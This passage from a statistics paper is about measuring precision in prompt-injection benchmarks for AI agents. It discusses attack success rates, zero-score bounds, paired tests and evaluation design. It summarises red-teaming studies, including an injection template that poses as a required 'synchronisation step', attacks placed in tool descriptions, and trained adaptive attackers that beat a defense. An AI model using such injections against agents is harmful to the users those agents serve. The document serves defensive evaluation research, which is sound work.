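In the earlier 40×6 illustration, where injection tasks account for 30% of the variance, the method gives about ±22.1 points instead of the correct ±23.0. If tasks made no difference and all the variance were noise, it would give about ±10.2 points instead of ±6.3. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a pigeonhole interval is conservative just because in theory it is for large tables.

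The choice of cluster can matter more than the choice of formula. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents become easier to attack when they remember which actions a user has approved. The study ran 508 AgentDojo cases in which a software layer blocked unapproved actions. With no earlier approvals, no attack succeeded. After approvals from 64 harmless tasks, the attack success rate on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was 35.1%.

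Their "target-cluster bootstrap" gives a 95% interval from 30.6 to 39.5 points for this increase. A target is one combination of a user task and an injection task. If an injection task occurs with 40 user tasks, it belongs to 40 clusters, and the bootstrap treats them as independent. The interval is therefore hardly wider than a naive one (±4.2 points with 508 rows). It reflects the uncertainty from drawing new pairs independently, but doesn't account for attacks that recur across pairs.

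### Scores of exactly zero

Some recent models resist every static attack in a test. *CT0* (2026), a paper on language models for cybersecurity, crossed 32 AgentDojo user tasks with two static attacks. The model alias3-max never carried out the attacker's goal in the resulting 64 runs. It completed the user's task in 56 of them, so it didn't avoid the attacks simply by failing to act.

When a score is zero, clustering and bootstrapping both give a standard error of zero. Every outcome equals the average, so all the deviations in the clustered formulas are zero. A bootstrap only draws outcomes that occurred, so every new dataset also scores zero, whether the evaluator draws runs, pairs, or whole tasks and attacks. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues found no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, they listed the bootstrap interval as "Degenerate" and treated the result as a negative control.

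The problem remains when only a few attacks succeed. Llama-3.3-70B's rate in the same experiment was 0.4%, which corresponds to two successes in 508 cases, with an interval from 0.0% to 1.1%. The lower limit is zero because many bootstrap datasets contain neither success, but the two successes prove that the true rate is above zero. The upper limit is probably also too low, since an exact binomial interval would reach about 1.4% even if all the cases were independent.

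To get an upper bound from zero successes, an evaluator can ask how high the true rate could be without making the result very surprising. If $n$ independent trials each succeed with probability $p$, the probability of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose an agent resists all 949 pairs in version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo, which cross 97 user tasks with 35 injection tasks within four suites. The bound depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial:

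| Trials | Upper bound | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 949 pairs | 0.32% | Success rate if the same pairs run again |
| 97 user tasks | 3.0% | Success rate on new user tasks with the existing attacks |
| 35 injection tasks | 8.2% | Success rate on new user tasks with new attacks |

The 0.32% bound assumes only that randomness is independent across runs. It still holds if the pairs have different success probabilities, because for a given average, unequal probabilities make zero successes less likely. If the agent is fully deterministic, rerunning the same pairs will give zero again, so this uncertainty disappears.

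To get a bound that applies to new tasks and attacks, the evaluator can choose 35 pairs so that no two share a user task or an injection task, because every suite has more user tasks than injection tasks. If the tasks and attacks are independent draws from a wider population, these pairs are 35 independent trials, and none succeeded. The other 914 pairs can lower the bound only if the evaluator assumes something about how outcomes vary within an injection task.

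The 8.2% bound corresponds to a population in which 8.2% of injection tasks always work and the rest never do. A sample of 35 injection tasks from that population would have a 5% chance of including none that work. Testing each injection task with more than one user task adds no information in this case, because the outcome is always the same. If each effective injection task worked with about half of all user tasks, the same data would bound the success rate at about 4%.

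Applying the 8.2% upper bound to AgentDojo's overall score requires another assumption, because the bound is for an average that weights each suite by its number of injection tasks. The overall score weights suites by their number of pairs, so the workspace suite counts for 59% of the score but has only 14 of the 35 injection tasks. If all the effective attacks were in the workspace suite, up to 19% of its attacks could work, and the upper bound for the overall score would be 11.4%.

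Published scores of zero also look less precise when the evaluator counts independent units. The counts come from the studies below, and the bounds from the formula above.

| Result | Rows | Bound from rows | Units | Bound from units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CT0*: no successful attacks | 64 | 4.6% | 2 attacks | 78% |
| Zhu: no policy violations | 240 | 1.2% | 12 task pairs | 22% |

In Zhu's experiment, an agent either received or didn't receive the information it needed to check a requirement before acting. The 240 results come from running 12 task pairs five times on each of four models. No violations were observed when the agent had the information. Without it, the agent violated the policy 10.0% of the time, and the interval for the difference runs from 4.6 to 16.3 points. That interval has a positive width only because results varied among the runs without the information. It doesn't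 account for uncertainty about the zero rate, and Zhu notes that observing no violations does not mean there is no risk.

The bound of 78% means that two attacks provide very little evidence about other attacks, not that alias3-max is likely to fail. Any confidence about how it handles other attacks has to come from other evidence.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The formula for zero successes is a special case of the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. If the trials are independent, a 95% interval of this kind contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. The Wilson upper bound uses a normal approximation. For zero successes it equals $z^2/(n+z^2)$, with $z=1.645$ for a one-sided 95% bound.

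A Bayesian bound also depends on the prior. A uniform prior treats all success rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near both ends. For zero successes, the one-sided bounds are:

| Method | 949 trials | 35 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.32% | 8.2% |
| Wilson | 0.28% | 7.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.31% | 8.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.20% | 5.3% |

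The choice of method changes the bound by a factor of about 1.6 at most, while counting 35 trials instead of 949 raises the exact bound by a factor of 26.

For low scores above zero, an evaluator can use the effective sample size in Wilson's formula. A model that Peng and colleagues trained to resist injections had an attack success rate of 4.7% on the 949 AgentDojo pairs, which gives a naive Wilson interval of 3.5% to 6.2%. With the effective sample size of 85 from the earlier illustration, the interval would be 1.8% to 11.5%. But that 85 depends on assumed variance shares. If a defense stops every injection task except one that always works, injection tasks account for most of the remaining variance, and the effective sample size is smaller.

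In a Bayesian crossed model, a score of zero provides almost no information about how much attacks differ, so the bound depends heavily on the prior. A prior that makes all attacks about equally effective gives a bound near 0.3%, while one that makes each attack succeed either always or never gives a bound of several percent.

As with CAISI's new attacks, these intervals don't account for attacks from a different source. When Peng and colleagues tested an earlier defense, Meta-SecAlign, on a benchmark without tools, a basic adaptive attack succeeded on 5.5% of examples. An attacker model trained against the defended model succeeded on 94.0% with ten attempts per example.

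A score of zero also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues report AgentDojo trials with no successful attacks under the default prompt, but the agents often put off financial actions that lacked some detail. AgentDojo's check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal, so a second analysis also counted attempts with wrong or missing details.

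*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that advised users during conversations about renting a home, most of which were scams. In 3,000 evaluations based on 20 scenario families, no model explicitly went along with an unsafe request. But the share of scams in which a model told the user to verify something, be careful or stop ranged from 0% to 96.3%. A model could therefore have a perfect score for unsafe compliance without warning any users.

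## Measured variance and the comparison of models and defenses

Evaluators often care more about which of two agents is safer, or whether a defense helps, than about one agent's exact attack success rate. If both systems face the same test cases, the difference between their success rates can be more precise than either rate alone, because an unusually effective attack raises both. The gain in precision depends on whether the two systems are vulnerable to the same attacks.

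### What a paired comparison cancels

Suppose two systems face the same $I$ user tasks crossed with the same $J$ injection tasks, with $K$ runs per pair. Each system has its own user-task effects, injection-task effects, interactions and run noise. Subtracting one outcome from the other gives

$$y^{(1)}_{ijk}-y^{(2)}_{ijk} = (\mu_1-\mu_2) + (a^{(1)}_i-a^{(2)}_i) + (b^{(1)}_j-b^{(2)}_j) + (g^{(1)}_{ij}-g^{(2)}_{ij}) + (e^{(1)}_{ijk}-e^{(2)}_{ijk})$$

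Effects that are equal on both systems cancel. If an injection task adds 30 points to the success rate on one system and 10 on the other, 20 points remain. This remainder is the system-by-attack interaction, and user tasks leave a system-by-task interaction in the same way. The variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\Delta A}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\Delta B}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\Delta AB}}{IJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\Delta e}}{IJK}$$

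where $\sigma^2_{\Delta B}$ is the variance of $b^{(1)}_j-b^{(2)}_j$ across injection tasks, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Pairing makes the numerators smaller but leaves the denominators alone. A suite with six injection tasks still has only six draws of the system-by-attack interaction.

If injection-task effects have the same variance $\sigma^2_B$ on both systems, then $\sigma^2_{\Delta B} = 2\sigma^2_B(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of effects. Testing the systems on different injection tasks would give $2\sigma^2_B$, so using the same tasks for both removes a fraction $r$ of this variance.

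The next table uses assumed numbers for illustration. Both systems have a 50% success rate on a 40×6 suite with one run per pair. As in earlier examples, user tasks account for 10% of the variance in each system's outcomes, while injection tasks, their interaction with user tasks, and run noise account for 30% each. The correlation $r$ applies to every component except run noise, which is independent.

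| Correlation between the systems | 95% interval for the difference | Interval that treats the 240 paired differences as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±32.5 points | ±8.9 points |
| 0.5 | ±23.2 points | ±7.2 points |
| 0.8 | ±15.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1 | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |

With a correlation of 0.8, pairing halves the width of the interval, but treating the paired differences as independent still makes the interval about 2.6 times too narrow. Using the row count as the sample size gives the correct width only when the two systems respond identically to every task and attack. If one system tends to resist the attacks that work on the other, the correlation is negative, and using the same attacks for both makes the estimated difference less precise.

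Pairing also does little to reduce the uncertainty when a defense is very strong. If the defended agent resists every attack, its injection-task effects are all zero and cannot cancel the undefended agent's effects. The difference then equals the undefended agent's score and is equally uncertain. In the illustration, an evaluator could be confident that such a defense helps, but the estimated reduction of 50 points would have an interval of ±23 points.

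### What McNemar's test assumes

The usual significance test for yes-or-no outcomes on the same cases comes from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. It sets aside the cases where the attack succeeds against both systems or neither. If the attack succeeds only against system 1 in $b$ cases and only against system 2 in $c$ cases, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The reasoning is like tossing a coin. If the systems are equally vulnerable, each case on which they disagree is equally likely to go either way.

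The test allows the two outcomes for one case to be related, but it treats different cases as independent, which they may not be in a crossed design. Suppose one of six injection tasks works against system 1 with all 40 user tasks and never works against system 2. The other five attacks produce 16 disagreements, all in the opposite direction. Then $b=40$ and $c=16$, so the statistic is 10.3 and the p-value is about 0.001, even though 40 of the 56 disagreements come from a single attack.

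An evaluator could instead calculate the difference in success rate for each injection task. If the 16 disagreements split as 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, the six differences are +100, −10, −10, −10, −5 and −5 points. Their average is 10 points with a standard error of 18, and a t test gives a p-value of about 0.6. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about which system would do better against new attacks.

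McNemar's test is suitable for a claim about these 240 cases alone, as long as randomness is independent between runs. It is somewhat conservative for such a claim. If the attack always works against one system and never against the other, the outcome of that case isn't random, but the test treats it as a coin toss.

### The reliability of agent rankings

Hardy and colleagues measured how the choice of tasks and scaffolds affects comparisons between agents, using 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Their study, from October 2026, is based on generalizability theory. The analyst first chooses what the ranking compares, called the object of measurement. The other things that vary, such as tasks, are conditions that could have been different. The reliability of the ranking is

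$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o+\sigma^2_\delta}$$

where $\sigma^2_o$ is the variance of true differences between the objects, and $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the variance of errors that can change their order. A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variance in the observed standings is error.

For a ranking of language models on one benchmark, with $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, the formula becomes

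$$E\rho^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{task×model}}}{T}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{S}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{TS}}$$

General task difficulty is not in the formula because it cancels when every model attempts the same tasks. Unlimited tasks would remove two of the three error terms, but the model-by-scaffold term would stay.

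The object can also be a complete system, meaning one model in one scaffold. Differences between scaffolds then count as true differences, and every remaining error term shrinks as tasks are added. Hardy and colleagues obtained these estimates for the nine benchmarks with enough tasks to analyze separately:

| Benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
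| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. A company choosing among finished agents can therefore trust these rankings much more than a researcher comparing the underlying models can. The largest gain from unlimited tasks, the 0.097 cited earlier, is on τ-bench Airline, a customer service benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 web tasks, the gain is only 0.005.

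The estimates for models are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. On Online-Mind2Web this agreement was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ in ability, so even a good benchmark will rank nearly equal models unreliably.

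Using more varied tasks can improve reliability even when adding more tasks of the same kind does not. In the study's projection, spreading the same total number of tasks over the nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

For absolute scores, such as a single agent's attack success rate, Hardy and colleagues found substantially lower reliability on every benchmark.

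The study also suggests how much pairing helps. In the pooled analysis, tasks within a benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.41 in log-odds, the interaction of tasks with scaffolds 1.03, and the interaction of tasks with models 0.88. Two models that attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold share the first two. A rough calculation from these estimates gives a correlation of

$$\frac{2.41^2+1.03^2}{2.41^2+1.03^2+0.88^2} \approx 0.90$$

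between the two models' task effects. For two scaffolds around the same model, the corresponding figure is 0.86. That comparison is closer to testing a defense, since many defenses are also software around a model.

However, the component that remains after pairing, the task-by-model interaction, is hard to estimate. It makes up about 4% of the total variance in the Bayesian analysis but averaged only 0.4% across non-Bayesian refits that each omitted one model. About a third of the task-model combinations had a single run, so the data provide little basis for separating this interaction from noise.

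The 22 benchmarks measure capability, such as writing code or finding information on websites, not safety. Their results don't establish whether two agents fall for the same attacks as consistently as they struggle with the same tasks.

### The same attack in a different place

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found large differences in how models respond to attacks. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo with one attack template, which claims that a tool will corrupt its output unless the agent first carries out a "synchronisation step" that is the attacker's goal. They put identical text either in a tool's output, as AgentDojo normally does, or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool. They call these places injection surfaces.

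The surface made a large difference for some models, but the direction varied. Averaged over the four suites, the attack success rate for Google's Gemini-3-Flash was 8.8% through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it was 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions.

Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and 35 of these (44.9%) changed order when the attack moved from outputs to descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would be expected to change order. A model's rank on one surface is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on the other. By a count from the published rates, two models are involved in 19 of the 35 reversals. Gemini-3-Flash is in 11 and GPT-4.1 is in nine, with one reversal between the two counted in both figures. Without these models, 16 of the remaining 55 pairs (29%) changed order.

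One published interval for the 44.9% runs from 33.3% to 57.7%. It comes from resampling model pairs, but the 78 pairs are built from only 13 models, each of which appears in 12 pairs, so the interval does not describe how the result would vary with a different set of models.

The number of test cases also differed between models, with 403 per surface for five models and 175 for the other eight. The smaller number is consistent with crossing five user tasks per suite with every injection task. Comparisons between surfaces for one model are therefore fully paired, but comparisons between models with different numbers of cases are not.

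### One data set with two kinds of uncertainty

To test whether models respond differently to the two surfaces, Sakib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all 6,830 attempts, with and without a separate surface effect for each model. They then calculated a likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the larger model fits. It was 1036.4 for 12 additional parameters, with a p-value of about $10^{-214}$. (The appendix gives 1351.5 with 26 degrees of freedom for the same comparison, but an interaction between 13 models and two surfaces has only 12.)

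This p-value is calculated as if the 6,830 attempts were independent. The regression includes an average effect for each injection task, but it has no user-task effects and does not allow for an attack that works unusually well on one model. This model-by-injection-task variation is large. Sakib and colleagues report that it exceeds the model-by-surface variation, although they do not give the sizes.

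Even so, it is safe to conclude that these models differ. Survey statisticians sometimes correct a statistic of this kind by dividing it by the design effect. The threshold for significance here is 21.0, so the design effect would have to be about 49 to make the result insignificant. The effect also has the same direction in all four suites for both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1.

Other results from the same data are much less certain. Sakib and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could predict which surface was more dangerous. For each model, they picked the surface with the higher attack success rate on three suites, then tested it on the fourth. This rule picked the more dangerous surface 76.9% of the time and raised the average attack success rate by 6.6 points compared with always using tool outputs. When they resampled whole models, the 95% interval for this gain ran from −1.5 to 18.2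 points.

The likelihood ratio uses thousands of attempts to test whether these 13 models differ from one another, whereas this interval estimates how much the rule would help with other models. That estimate rests on only 13 observations, two of which show very large effects. A separate test gives another reason for caution about other models. When the researchers predicted the surface for a model from models of other families, the success rate was 30.5%, lower than the 37.5% from always attacking through tool outputs.

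A fairer comparison of the two kinds of uncertainty uses a single quantity, the increase in success rate from tool outputs to the worse surface, which averaged 9.1 points. Resampling the 52 combinations of model and suite gives an interval of 4.4 to 14.3 points, while resampling the 13 models gives 1.6 to 21.1 points. Treating each model's four suites as independent therefore makes the interval about half as wide. The median increase per model was only 1.4 points, and without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 the average falls to 2.1.

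### Defenses on two surfaces

Sakib and colleagues also compared three defenses on the banking suite, using the same test cases and the same three models for each:

| Setting | Attacks through tool outputs | Attacks through tool descriptions | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking tool outputs as data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
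| Filtering the available tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request appears to help against attacks in tool outputs but not against attacks in tool descriptions. The filter stopped both kinds of attack, but the agents completed less than half as many user tasks.

The table does not give enough information for McNemar's test, which requires the number of attacks the defense stopped and the number it enabled. The rates for tool outputs fit 26 successful attacks out of 144 without a defense and 15 with the repeated request. If all 15 are among the original 26, the defense stopped 11 attacks and enabled none, and the p-value is about 0.001. If none are, the defense stopped 26 attacks and enabled 15 others, and the p-value is about 0.09.

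Neither p-value would apply to new attacks. With three models, 144 rows correspond to 48 task-attack pairs, the number produced by crossing the 16 banking user tasks with three injection tasks. If the subset has that design, the 7.7-point improvement was measured on only three attacks. Pairing cannot make the estimate of the filter's 18.1-point reduction more precise, because no attack succeeded against the defended agents.

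### When runs vary more than tasks

Some evaluations have found more variation between runs of the same task than between tasks. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested customer service agents on 213 scenarios in which a simulated caller speaks to the agent. They examined the sources of variance for four agents, with five runs per scenario. For task completion, which a program checks, differences between runs accounted for 53% to 67% of each agent's variance, and differences between scenarios accounted for the rest. Run variance was also larger on every other measure, except for one agent's faithfulness to its instructions, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% of the variance and runs for 40.4%.

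Randomness can affect phone conversations in more ways than it can affect AgentDojo's fixed requests, because the simulated caller is itself a language model and may say something different in every run. Bogavelli and colleagues used software to check each conversation and repeat the 12% in which the caller had made an error. Legitimate differences between callers still contribute to the run variance.

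A second analysis included all four agents at once and estimated the interaction between agents and scenarios. The results for task completion were:

| Type of call | Scenario | Agent | Agent-by-scenario interaction | Runs and other noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 27.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 57.9% |
| IT support | 18.6% | 20.5% | 14.3% | 46.6% |
| Healthcare human resources | 20.9% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 49.1% |

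The interaction, which is the part of scenario difficulty that pairing cannot remove, accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance across all measures, with a median of 11%. For task completion, the shares imply a correlation of 0.57 to 0.70 between two agents' scenario effects, compared with the 0.90 calculated from the pooled benchmarks of Hardy and colleagues. The two figures are on different scales, one for probabilities and the other for log-odds, but both are below 1.

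Run noise also limits how much pairing helps. For the airline calls, testing two agents on the same scenarios instead of different ones would reduce the variance of the difference between their scores by 28% with one run per scenario and by 54% with five. Pairing removes the variance due to shared scenario difficulty, which makes up a larger share of the total when more runs reduce the noise.

### How much a single run can mislead

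Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two randomness settings and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

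As in Bhowmik's tests, setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and every later step builds on that change. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens, after which one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

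A reported improvement of two or three points can therefore be noise if each agent ran only once. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement requires about nine runs of each agent, and the same chance of detecting a one-point improvement requires 36. These run counts are for detecting improvement on the same 500 tasks, not on programming tasks in general.

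The published scores make it possible to estimate how much of the variance comes from runs. If runs are independent, the share is

$$\frac{N s^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $s$ the standard deviation between runs and $\bar p$ the average score. For the model Devstral-2, with a score of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points in one of the scaffolds, the share is about 26%. For DeepSWE-preview, with 34.4% and 1.5 points in the other scaffold, it is about 50%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these shares are approximate. They suggest that run noise is substantial in programming tasks too, but that differences between tasks are at least as large for these two agents.

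The choice of attacks can matter even when run noise is large, because noise averages out over every task-attack pair in a crossed suite, while variation between injection tasks averages out over only the injection tasks. Suppose run noise accounted for 60% of the variance in a 40×6 suite and injection tasks for 10%. With one run per pair, noise would contribute 0.60/240 = 0.0025 to the relative variance of the score, and injection tasks would contribute 0.10/6 = 0.0167, nearly seven times as much.

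### Evidence on user tasks and injection tasks

The studies of real agents discussed here do not report separate variance components for user tasks and injection tasks. Hardy et al., Bogavelli et al., and Bjarnason et al. studied capability benchmarks, which have no injection tasks. Sakib et al. used AgentDojo and had the outcomes needed to estimate both components, but they report only which interaction was larger. The 30% share for injection tasks in the illustrations is therefore an assumption.

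Attack success rates for older models vary widely between suites. Sakib and colleagues tested attacks delivered through tool outputs against the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and measured success rates of 92.0% in the Slack suite, 55.6% in banking, 45.7% in travel and 20.0% in workspace. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates ranged from 10.0% in workspace to 64.0% in Slack. With differences this large, the overall score depends heavily on how many test cases each suite contributes.

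Differences between attack goals within a suite matter more for the variance of the suite's score. The success rates that CAISI and Alizadeh and colleagues found for individual injection tasks suggest that the tasks are not all about equally effective, although the rates do not give a variance component.

Converting an assumed share of the variance into a spread of success rates makes it easier to judge whether the share is realistic. If the overall attack success rate is 50%, a share of 30% means that the average success rates of individual injection tasks have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. A share of 5% corresponds to 11 points, and the 2.6% share that is enough to double the variance of a 40×6 suite's score corresponds to only 8 points.

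## Designing and reporting a crossed agent evaluation

A designer has to choose how many user tasks and injection tasks to write before anyone has measured how much results vary across tasks of each kind. Even a rough guess at these variance components shows which list is too short.

### Splitting a fixed number of cells

Suppose an evaluator can afford $N = I \times J$ cells, with one run in each. In the variance formula for a crossed average, the terms for interaction and run noise then have $N$ in the denominator, so they are the same for every shape of grid. The evaluator only needs to minimize the other two terms:

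$$\frac{\sigma^2_A}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_B}{J} = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_B\,I}{N}$$

Another user task reduces the first term but increases the second, because it leaves room for fewer injection tasks. Setting the derivative with respect to $I$ to zero gives $I^2 = N\sigma^2_A/\sigma^2_B$. Since $N = IJ$, the best split is

$$\frac{I}{J} = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_B}$$

If injection tasks have three times the variance of user tasks, the evaluator should use three times as many of them. The following illustrative figures again assume that user tasks account for 10% of the variance, injection tasks for 30%, and interaction and run noise for 60%. A grid of nine user tasks and 27 injection tasks has 243 cells and an effective sample size of about 40. A suite of 40 user tasks and six injection tasks has 240 cells but an effective sample size of only 18. At a success rate of 50%, the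 95% interval is ±15.4 percentage points for the first design and ±23.0 for the second.

InjecAgent has 17 user tasks and 62 attacks, which is close to this ratio. AgentDojo's original workspace suite had almost seven user tasks for every injection task, about 20 times the best ratio under these assumptions.

The shares may be wrong, however, and a small pilot study estimates them poorly. A nearly square grid is a reasonable precaution:

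| Grid | Effective size if user tasks have 10% and injection tasks 30% | Effective size if the two shares are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 40×6 | 18 | 38 |
| 15×16 | 36 | 35 |
| 9×27 | 40 | 25 |

Even with the best complete grid, doubling the number of both tasks and attacks quadruples the runs but only about doubles the effective sample size. For example, an 18×54 grid takes 972 runs to reach an effective sample size of 85.

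### Leaving most of the grid empty

An evaluator can also run only some of the pairs. If the $R$ runs cover $R$ different pairs and every task on a list appears equally often, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_A}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_B}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{AB}+\sigma^2_e}{R}$$

Only the last term depends on the number of runs. In the 40×6 suite it is small compared with the injection-task term, so most of the 240 runs add little precision.

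To see how little, suppose the evaluator shuffles the 40 user tasks and deals out the six injection tasks in turn, like cards, so that each user task gets one. Four injection tasks then appear seven times and two appear six times. By Owen's formula for grids with gaps, the relative variance is

$$\frac{1\times 0.10 + 6.7\times 0.30 + 0.60}{40} = 0.068$$

The effective sample size is about 15. The other 200 runs would raise it only to 18 and narrow the interval from ±25.5 to ±23.0 points. The shuffle matters because a designer who matched tasks to attacks by hand might give one attack all the easy user tasks.

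This design is also easier to analyze because no user task appears twice. Rows are related only through their injection tasks, so the evaluator can cluster on injection task alone. With six clusters, the interval still needs a t multiplier of about 2.6.

If the evaluator instead pairs each of 40 injection tasks with a different user task, the 40 runs are independent observations. This design has the same effective sample size as the 9×27 grid with a sixth of the runs, but the evaluator must write 80 tasks instead of 36.

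### What the complete grid still provides

Skipping cells in the task-by-attack grid loses information. With only one run per user task, an evaluator can't tell whether an attack failed because the user task is resistant, because the task and attack are a bad match, or by chance. The evaluator needs to run user tasks against several attacks to estimate the interaction between task and attack, and to repeat runs of the same pair to separate that interaction from run noise.

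Complete grids are also better at catching rare failures. If only three of the 240 pairs lead to a successful attack, each with a different user task, the 40-run design has about a 58% chance of missing all three. Designers often use complete grids for this reason. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that help with everyday tasks, enumerates the combinations of safety rules and attack strategies for each task to ensure "comprehensive coverage". People then review the resulting scenarios.

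If the main goal is to find failures, though, running every case equally often may not be the best approach. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Chowdhury, 2026) used earlier results to decide which scenarios to run next and prioritized failures with serious consequences. With 50 trials, its method found 86% of the failures that an ideal search would have found, weighted by impact, compared with 25% for uniform allocation. The advantage shrank with more trials. The success rate in such a search isn't an estimate of the average ASR, because the method deliberately returns to scenarios where the agent fails.

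Full crossing also makes paired comparisons more precise. In the earlier example, where the two agents' task and attack effects have a correlation of 0.8, the interval for their difference on new tasks and attacks was ±15.2 points with the complete 40×6 grid. It would be ±19.4 points with the 40 balanced pairs. If the claim covers new user tasks but only the existing six attacks, the interval is ±6.2 points with the complete grid and ±13.5 points with the balanced pairs. The complete grid therefore helps most when comparing systems on a fixed list of attacks.

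### The cost of an attack and the cost of a run

Writing tasks takes time, and running them costs money, so the best design depends on both prices. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of writing one user task and one injection task, and $c_R$ the cost of one run. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

$$I \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_A}{c_A}}, \qquad J \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_B}{c_B}}, \qquad R \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{AB}+\sigma^2_e}{c_R}}$$

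If this calls for more runs than there are pairs, the evaluator should run the complete grid.

The cost of a run varies widely. AgentDojo's 629 cases cost about $35 with GPT-4o, or six cents each. For coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) sets a base limit of $1.50 in model costs per user turn in one of its harnesses. An adaptive attack on a single pair can require many model calls. The table assumes a budget of $3,000, $60 to write each task, and the same variance shares as before. The $20 cost per run is also an assumption.

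| Cost per run | Best design | Effective size | Best complete grid | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | 18×31, all 558 pairs | 61 | the same | 61 |
| $1.50 | 16×28, 240 of 448 pairs | 51 | 15×25, 375 pairs | 49 |
| $20 | 12×21, 51 of 252 pairs | 29 | 6×14, 84 pairs | 22 |

Full crossing is therefore hardly wasteful when runs cost a few cents. At $1.50 per run it loses little precision, and at $20 it reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter. Injection tasks outnumber user tasks in all three cases.

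The calculation changes for someone who reuses an existing suite, since its tasks are already written. Completing the 40×6 grid after the first 40 runs costs $300 at $1.50 per run and raises the effective size from 15 to 18. Spending the same $300 on five new injection tasks, and distributing all 11 across the 40 user tasks, raises it to 22. A language model could write new attacks more cheaply, but five variations on the same idea would count as fewer than five attacks.

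Hardy and colleagues calculated similar savings for ranking models on capability benchmarks. The full set of runs on their nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. They project that a balanced allocation would be about as reliable for $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

Repeated runs of the same pair are rarely the best use of money when estimating an overall ASR, but they matter more for claims about individual cells. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the reliability of differences between cells, pooled over three tasks, was 0.39 with one run and 0.76 with five. Reaching 0.8 would take about six runs. As a compromise, an evaluator can repeat a random subset of pairs, which is enough to estimate run noise.

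### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge the precision of a score and to recalculate it for a different claim.

1. The number of levels of every factor. This includes user tasks, injection tasks, templates and the people or models that wrote the attacks. A short list limits the effective sample size however many rows the evaluator adds.

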